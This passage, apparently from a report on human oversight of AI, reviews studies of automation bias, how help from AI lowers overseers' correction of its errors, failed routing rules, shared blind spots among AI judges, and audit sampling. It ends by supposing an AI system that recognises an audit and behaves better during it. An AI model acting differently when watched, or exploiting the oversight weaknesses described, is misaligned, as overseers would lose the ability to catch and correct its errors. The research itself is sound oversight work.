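A trial with ordinary GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt that poor questions were the whole problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians from the same specialties decided how to manage five patient cases in which several courses of action could be reasonable. Those who had GPT-4 scored at least six points higher on average than those with only conventional resources. If physicians were just bad at using the model, they should have struggled here too. Perhaps they were more open to suggestions about treatment than about diagnosis, where they already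 had a firm opinion, or perhaps a list of possible next steps is easier to use than a rival diagnosis, but neither trial can show which explanation is right.

An experimenter could give some physicians GPT-4's best answer to each case to see whether they struggle to get good answers from the model or to judge them. If they scored close to 92%, the problem was getting the answer out of the model. If they stayed at about 76%, they were rejecting good advice. The experimenter could also use the transcripts to count how often GPT-4 named the right diagnosis but the physician submitted another.

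Laypeople using language models seem to have had the opposite problem. The freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues paid to check GPT-4's answers grew more confident in its wrong answers as they researched them, and giving them a list of questions to investigate didn't help. They had little knowledge to help them reject a plausible mistake, whereas Goh's physicians may have been confident enough in their own opinions to reject a correct answer. Both groups needed to know when the model was right. Advice to trust it more would have helped the physicians but not the laypeople, who needed the opposite advice.

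### Finding a flaw and knowing that it matters

AI systems also face the problem of relevance when they work alone on a question with no fixed answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two AI research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

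The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing most of the equipment faults they encountered. Their first ideas resembled the human researchers' early approaches. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents misjudged what their results meant and what to do next. The agent working on data for tables tried a few ways of detecting a change, saw them fail in small tests, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had given up on all six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

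Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI tools, and those reviews mentioned many of the flaws that the human experts later found. For instance, one AI reviewer wrote that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that nothing would work, an objection Nguyen also raised. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. One review tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

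A list of 20 possible flaws in a drug analysis helps an overseer notice problems, but she still has to recognise that the twelve-week trials matter more than the other 19 items combined. Seeing what is relevant involves both finding flaws and ranking them, and AI tools have so far been better at finding them. Even finding them fails when the tool starts from the wrong question. For example, subtasks about gardening did not improve detection of a deceptive tutor.

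Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The core team also disclosed that some members were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. Some co-authors attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or getting stuck on an early idea rather than poor judgment. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems. The results date from mid-2026, though, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

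Some newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and completed five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. People set the agent's field in one or two sentences, and this small amount of human judgment about what was worth studying had a large effect on the kind of research it did.

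### When the experts were wrong

Physicists had the opposite experience with questions that had definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each had an answer, usually a number, that was easy to check and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under $3 each.

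Astra at first seemed to have done worse, because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong when they differed from the specialists' solutions. The specialists then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases.

These experts had chosen the problems and knew their fields as well as anyone, but they were wrong and the AI was right. An overseer therefore can't decide whom to believe from expertise alone, since always siding with the specialist would have meant rejecting several correct answers. Always siding with the AI doesn't work either, because it would have meant accepting two bad papers in Kirgis's experiment.

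The physicists could resolve their disagreements by repeating the calculation, finding the line where the two versions differed, and checking which was right. Agreement was also evidence that an answer was correct, since two people, or a person and an AI, are unlikely to reach the same long number through different mistakes. That evidence was imperfect because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and both sides could have copied an error from the same published formula.

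A dispute about whether a research question is worth six days can't be settled by finding such a line. Chandra and colleagues think current agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting, and they are not good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. This is the researchers' impression from working with agents, which they did not measure. They also say physicists are far from agreeing on what makes a problem interesting, so part of the difference may concern what people want from physics rather than what agents can recognize.

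### Having a reason to rely on a machine

Machines may still be capable of judgment. For a century, formulas have matched clinicians at interpreting evidence, and Astra did better than physicists on some of their own calculations. The agents that failed at open-ended research were a few months old at the time, and better agents may learn which flaws matter.

A machine can judge well without giving its overseer a reason to rely on it. When the physicians in Goh's study saw GPT-4's suggestions, nobody had shown them that it would score 92% on those cases. If they rejected a correct diagnosis, that may have been sensible given what they knew, even though it lowered their scores. A physician who accepted everything GPT-4 wrote would have scored higher, but would have had no better reason to trust it. On a task where GPT-4 was usually wrong, accepting everything would have been overreliance on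 a large scale.

Meehl's test for an expert's hunches also applies to an AI system's judgments. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system whether twelve-week trials of a drug support a ten-year stroke forecast, and the answer is yes. The answer may be right, and the explanation may be better than any she could write, but she needs to know how often the system has been right about similar questions. If the health service had tested it on 40 old forecasts with known outcomes, giving it only the evidence available at the time, and it had been right about 36, she could expect it to be right between 76% and 97% of the time on similar forecasts. She could rely on that record without being able to follow the statistics herself.

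The record helps only if the new case is like the old ones. Astra's 49 out of 50 is excellent evidence of skill at well-defined calculations but very little evidence of skill at judging which problems are worth solving. If the 40 old forecasts were all for drugs that work in a familiar way, and the new drug works by a new mechanism, the pharmacist has to decide whether that difference matters. She could ask a second AI system, but then she would need a reason to rely on that system.

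## When help stops people from correcting the AI

An overseer who can't tell when an AI system is wrong can still become more accurate by agreeing with it more often. Suppose the AI is right on 65% of cases, and an overseer working alone is right on 75% of those cases and 40% of the others. She then copies the AI's answer on 40% of all cases, picked at random, and works alone on the rest.

| | Working alone | Copying 40% at random |
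|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI is right | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy where the AI is wrong | 40% | 24% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 63% | 64% |

Her accuracy rises by one point, but she corrects 40% fewer of the AI's errors and often repeats mistakes she used to catch.

Copying the AI's answers at random moves a person's accuracy towards the AI's. This helps people who are less accurate than the AI, but it can't make them more accurate than the AI. To outperform it, they have to accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. Random copying is a useful baseline for experiments because if help changes people's answers in about the way random copying would, they aren't telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

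### An experiment with nearly 4,000 questions

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI system had deceived its user, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Other questions covered facts, customs and logic. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited online.

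In one condition, raters worked unaided. In a second, they saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, much as in the delegation method of Xu and colleagues. The committee's answer was the most common answer among three raters.

Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones:

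| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong (12.7%). They call the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong the risk (15.5%), because relying on people for those questions would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew whether to believe people or the AI would score 78.0%, the AI's own 65.3% plus the 12.7% opportunity. The correction rate is the opportunity divided by the AI's error rate, or about 37%.

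A second AI system would have been less useful than the committees. On the test questions, always choosing correctly between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would give 74.9% accuracy, while doing the same with either model and people would give at least 78.1%. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions.

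The next table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The whole-number percentages follow from the others.

| | All questions | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Always choosing the right source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, against Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72% |
| Unaided, against Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
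| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71% |

An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would probably adopt the subtasks, which came with a two-point gain. It would not notice that its overseers now corrected 22% of the AI's errors instead of 36%. The last column shows that, with either kind of help, even a perfect method of choosing between people and the AI would achieve less, because the people had fewer right answers of their own to contribute.

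The raters did little better than if they had copied Sonnet's answers at random. Where Sonnet was right, their accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. Enough random copying to produce that rise would have cut the rate at which they corrected Sonnet's mistakes to about 25%, and the observed rate was even lower, at 20.6%. For the subtasks, the same calculation gives about 17%, and the observed rate was 21.8%. This comparison is rough, partly because the models could search the web for two of the question sets when tested alone but not when helping people.

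Shi and colleagues do not treat the differences between conditions as causal. They ran the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. All the unaided ratings of the household robot's tasks came from 11 people, compared with 21 and 43 in the other two conditions. But the correction rate fell by a similar amount with two methods and two models, and it also fell among the Google DeepMind raters who saw an AI's verdicts.

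### How the raters went wrong

Sonnet's suggestions offered alternatives that were meant to protect people, but often didn't. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on one set of questions about deception, and only 16% did on the questions about preferred replies.

In one conversation, a user asked an AI system which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group, and the system's answer assumed the user was male. When the user then asked what their gender was, the system replied that it had no information about that. The answer key counts this as deception, and all three unaided raters agreed in under a minute. Sonnet's list included a tentative statement that the reply was deceptive and a firm one that it was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw the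 list chose the firm one.

Some of the losses in accuracy affected safety directly. On detailed plans that the household robot should have refused, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy rose on safe plans, because people with help approved more plans, whether safe or not.

Help can also mislead people when the AI's answer is right. For one question, raters had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was right, but the aided raters saw only its subtasks, some already filled in. Each of the three started from a different filled-in fact and named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters had found the right one.

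### Why routing failed

A routing rule could in principle recover the people's right answers by choosing between their answer and the AI's on each question. It beats the AI alone only if it chooses the people on more questions where only they are right (the opportunity) than where only the AI is right (the risk). When only one of the two was right, it was the unaided committee 45% of the time (12.7 out of 28.2) and Sonnet 55%. Always using the people's answers would therefore score almost three points lower than using Sonnet alone, so the rule needs some evidence of which one is right.

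The usual sign is confidence. Shi and colleagues measured the AI's confidence in several ways, including what it stated and how often five of its answers to the same question agreed. They then tried three kinds of rule:

- Use whichever source is more confident.
- Use the people when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.
- Predict from both confidence scores which source is right.

The researchers tested these rules in 260 configurations, each combining a question set, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting it, and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

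Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters, while chance would give 50%. Rescaling the scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time doesn't necessarily make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

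The AI was also sometimes consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's wrong answer in 39 cases where the people were right, because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed. On some logic puzzles, two raters wrongly agreed that the answer was unknown, and the rule chose their answer over the AI's correct but less consistent one.

Other rules rarely chose the people. With Gemini, the threshold rule chose them on 54 of 3,163 test questions. The rule that predicted who was right never chose them, so it missed all 418 chances to correct the AI.

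Shi and colleagues also had a language model send each question to people or to the AI according to the question's subject. They based its instructions on the strengths that Xu and colleagues had found in people, such as recognising social manipulation. Sorting by subject caught more of the AI's errors than comparing confidence did, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers, and on average it did no better than the AI alone. The subjects where people had an advantage in Xu and colleagues' study poorly predicted where they would have one in Shi and colleagues' study.

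The failures were worst on the three sets of questions about deception and unsafe actions, where an overseer would most want a correction. On those sets, the subject-based rule and the one that compared consistency both missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five sets.

Helping people is also less valuable when questions are routed between them and the AI. The rule that compared confidence already used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of the questions, so people learning to agree with it added little. But the corrections they stopped making still lowered accuracy. On questions the AI got wrong, routing to people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to people who hadn't. If an organisation plans to combine people's answers with the AI's, it should probably collect them before anyone sees what the AI thinks.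 Google DeepMind's successful routing used raters who saw evidence but no verdict.

### Results from 106 experiments

Earlier research raised a similar concern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

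People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Type of comparison | Combination against the better of people or AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

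The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them, but those tasks went significantly better than choices among fixed options.

One group of researchers used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is what they would have scored by copying the AI's answers on about three-quarters of the reviews, chosen at random. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, higher than either scored separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

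The pattern is discouraging for oversight because approving or rejecting work is a choice between fixed options, and AI systems now outperform their overseers on many more tasks than they did in 2023. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, the focus of much of the research, made no significant difference to the results.

Results vary enormously around the average, and most of the experiments used older AI systems. The average also measures only how accurate the person and the AI are together. If the law requires a person to make the decision, or if the AI's rare errors have very serious consequences, a combination that scores slightly below the AI alone may still be the right choice for an organisation. The organisation then needs to know how many of those errors the person catches.

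Rejecting right answers can be a larger problem than accepting wrong ones. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim in its title. This could happen if, for example, an AI is right on 95 scans in 100. A doctor who rejects a tenth of its right answers would make nine or ten mistakes, while one who accepts every answer would make only five but provide no check on the AI.

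### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking carefully oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, repeats the standard distinction between two resulting errors. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

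*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but they still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

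The review also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that there was no cancer. Both experiments were small and contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that AI errors can mislead doctors, but not how often this happens in practice.

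Computer help does stop people from correcting errors at work. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Explanations don't reliably help doctors notice when an AI's advice is wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* reports a study in which physicians saw AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. Depending on the kind, they were right about 93% or 85% of the time when the advice was correct, but only about 24% or 26% of the time when it was wrong.

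Forty clinicians looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with an AI's help and once without, at least two weeks apart. Half of them had the AI first. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI oversight, cites the experiment as evidence that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI's help. The overall result is more encouraging than that headline figure suggests, because the clinicians made far fewer errors with the AI than without it.

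| | Without the AI's diagnosis | With the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 88% | 99% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 77% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the study's counts of who was right on each reading. The correction rate fell by ten points, but unlike Shi's raters, the clinicians could still mostly tell when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they could look at the ligament and check. To raise their accuracy from 88% to 99% by copying the AI on randomly chosen readings, they would have had to copy it nearly all the time, and they would have caught only about 5% of its errors instead of the 67% they did catch.

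The 45.5% figure is probably too high an estimate of the bias. It counts 132 readings in which a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. In about 64 other readings, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. People don't always give the same answer when they read a scan twice, so some of the 132 changes would have happened without the AI.

In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them at all, even though it had. An organisation therefore can't find out how much its overseers rely on an AI by asking them.

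### Whether using AI erodes skill

An overseer can reject a wrong answer only if she still has the skill to recognise it. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas. In procedures done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

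The six-point drop is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, and the two three-month periods could differ in season and in the patients who came in. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

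| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they did neither better nor worse than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage. Still, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

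Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The drop may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. An organisation whose overseers use AI every day and occasionally have to work without it could still see this drop, since their position is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

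### Warnings and training

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness to counter automation bias. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

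Knowing that an AI can make mistakes seems to be only weak protection against them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's ordinary advice, and half received advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians given the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The course didn't prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

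The clinicians who read knee scans were also warned. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. A coloured indicator on the screen showed that confidence. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low.

*Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that oversight also requires time, information, authority and independence. A doctor with 30 seconds per case can understand automation bias and still have no chance to act on that knowledge.

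### Deciding first and hiding the AI's answer

There is less evidence about other remedies than the number of recommendations suggests. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly proposed remedies without assessing whether they worked. It mentions one remedy that researchers have tested in experiments, cognitive forcing, or designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In the simplest version, people make their own decision before they see the advice.

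An AI's mistakes can sway people even when they have given their own answer before seeing the AI's. This happened to the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

The greater benefit may be the record it leaves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Suppose the pharmacist notes on Thursday that twelve-week trials can't support the stroke forecast, reads the AI's defence of the forecast, and approves the report on Friday. Because of her note, a colleague can ask what changed her mind. After a hundred such reports, the health service could also see whether her changes of mind corrected more errors than they introduced.

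An organisation can also withhold the AI's verdict. Google DeepMind did this for every question by showing only evidence, and the correction rate did not fall. An organisation could instead hide the AI's answer only when it is likely to mislead. The researchers who ran the knee-scan experiment estimated the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans in 200 where its output was least decisive. Clinicians would have made 77 errors by following the AI, instead of 132, and would have lost only 27 of the 833 corrections it had prompted. Their total number of errors would have fallen from 290 to 265.

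That is an estimate from existing answers, and nobody repeated the test with the diagnoses hidden. The researchers also used the same data to choose which scans to hide, which makes the benefit look larger. The method can't help when the AI is confidently wrong.

Hiding the AI's answers may also become harder to justify as AI improves. In a simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding doubtful predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing all of them was better when the AI was more accurate. An organisation that looks only at total accuracy would therefore stop hiding answers once its AI became more accurate than its staff. It would gain some accuracy but lose the independent judgments it needs to catch the AI's errors.

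### Feedback and planted errors

Overseers might learn when to trust an AI if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of the 74 papers in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave people that chance. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers gave participants the right answer after each case in at least some conditions.

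| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Comparisons with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The figures again show how people and AI together did compared with the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback and with a gain when they did. One possible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations accompany wrong answers. Without it, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

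The evidence is still limited. Only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and their average effect could be zero. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so those who received it may also have had easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

The health service could use planted errors to train the pharmacist, and they would also give feedback to other overseers who seldom learn whether they or the AI was right. The trial with AI-trained physicians used planted errors to measure the harm from bad advice, but none of this research tests whether seeing them regularly makes overseers better at catching real errors.

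Such a programme would have to score overseers separately on the cases the AI gets wrong. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-level data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. Following a better AI improves accuracy, but so can copying its answers at random. If an overseer's score rises from 80% to 90% over six months while she catches fewer of the planted errors, she has learned to agree with the AI.

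## Deciding what to do about the remaining gap

Suppose the health service has trained its reviewers, improved its tools and corrected its answer key, but the reviewers still make more mistakes than specialists with ample time. It can bring in specialists, give the AI less to do, require output that reviewers can check, have other AI systems judge the work, or withhold approval. It should start by listing the errors its reviewers missed, because each option suits different errors.

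### Specialists, narrower tasks and checkable output

Specialists are worth paying for if they score well above the pharmacists with the same tools and deadline. If the service receives 400 reports a year and a specialist needs three days for each, reviewing them all takes 1,200 working days a year, which means paying five to six full-time salaries. Sending specialists only the stroke forecasts would cost much less. Training the pharmacists is also cheaper, but it works only for errors with visible signs. Both approaches fail once the AI's work is too hard for the specialists as well. The service would notice this when specialists start missing planted errors or disagreeing with each other about the same report.

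Narrowing the AI's task makes sense when its errors cluster in one part of the work. If most of them are in ten-year forecasts, the AI could summarise the trials and costs and leave the forecast to a person. The service then loses whatever the AI did well in forecasting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies keep a list of the actions their systems may take and how much human approval each needs.

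A limit like this fails when unsuitable cases get past it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test, requests outside the system's scope made up about 6% of the data used to set its rules. When their share rose to 30%, only about 75% of the answers it accepted were right. An organisation can spot such a rise early if someone regularly counts the out-of-scope cases.

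Requiring checkable output helps with errors that a reviewer would recognise if she could see the working. The service could demand a quotation for every figure, calculations she can rerun, a list of assumptions and, for the few claims that allow it, a formal proof. The AI may then have to leave out good answers that it can't support in these ways. Reviewers may also spend their time on whatever is easiest to check. The service can test for this by planting errors in both the figures and the assumptions, then seeing whether the requirement helps reviewers catch more of both or only more wrong figures.

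### Having another AI judge the work

An AI judge is a good fit when the remaining gap is too large or too technical for the available reviewers, as long as someone can still establish the right answer for a sample of cases. Producing verdicts takes little effort, so most of the work is in finding out how good they are.

To validate a judge, specialists audit a random sample of reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. The service then calculates what share of the sound reports and what share of the faulty reports the judge passed. Overall accuracy can be high even when the judge passes most of the faulty reports. Suppose 90% of reports are sound, and the judge passes 97% of those and 60% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%, but a judge that passed every report would be right 90% of the time.

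The two rates also allow the service to correct the judge's overall pass rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this formula:

share of reports that are sound = (share of all reports passed − share of faulty reports passed) ÷ (share of sound reports passed − share of faulty reports passed)

The judge in the example passes 93.3% of all reports, so the formula gives (93.3 − 60) ÷ (97 − 60), or 90%. If the judge passes only 90% of next year's reports, the formula gives 81%. A drop of about three points in the pass rate therefore means a nine-point drop in quality.

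Errors in the two rates also distort the result. An audit of 300 reports would include only about 30 faulty ones, so the 60% would be uncertain by about 18 points either way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the audited sample and the judge's verdicts.

Validating an AI judge can take more human work than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to exam questions, which made 56 pairings. Even under ideal conditions, only six pairings could have measured a model's accuracy with fewer human labels than a direct audit of its answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy this way would have taken about four times as many labels as a direct audit. These results concern average accuracy,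 and a judge that is poor at measuring that may still be useful for choosing which reports people should look at again.

### Shared blind spots

A human audit can reveal errors that a check by a second AI judge would miss. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, two AI judges agreed with each other 96.3% of the time but with the majority of three human raters only about 91% of the time.

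*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, describes a better check. A second judge re-marked 3,000 answers without seeing the first judge's verdicts, and the two disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then marked those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed. After weighting, the first judge matched the human on 91.4% of answers. When the judges disagreed, the human sided with the first judge three times in five. These figures imply that reviewing only the disagreements would have missed about 60% of the first judge's errors, because the second judge agreed with it on those answers.

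Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem as a formula. If two judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%, and if they always make the same errors, it rises to 10%.

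In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

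Contradictions reveal some shared errors without an answer key. The researchers asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so this test misses its mistake.

Adding more judges also adds less evidence than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small models. They calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation, which gives about 3.5 for these ten. Three much stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had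 a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models share more of their errors. A different type of judge may not help either, because the specialised decision models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tended to make mistakes on the same cases as language models. The service should therefore reserve part of its human audit for reports that every AI judge passed, because shared errors show up only there.

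### What an audit can show

Suppose specialists check 300 randomly chosen reports that the judge passed and find no errors. If 1% of such reports were faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses an exact version of this limit that allows for errors in the sample. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

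The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on how many cases the AI handles, so audits save the most when there are many cases. Auditing 300 of the service's 400 yearly reports would cost three-quarters as much as having specialists review them all. For an AI system that answers a million questions a year, the same 300 checks would cost a tiny fraction of a full review.

The result applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 1% of the reports concern children's medicines, the audit will include about three of them, and finding no errors in three reports is compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. A random audit would need about 30,000 reports to include 300 on children's medicines, so sampling them separately takes far less reviewing.

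An AI system might also recognise an audit and behave better during it. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose a random sample of real cases in advance, keep the choice sealed while the AI works, and have people mark the results afterwards. The proposal rests on mathematical arguments and simulations, with no test on a real AI system.

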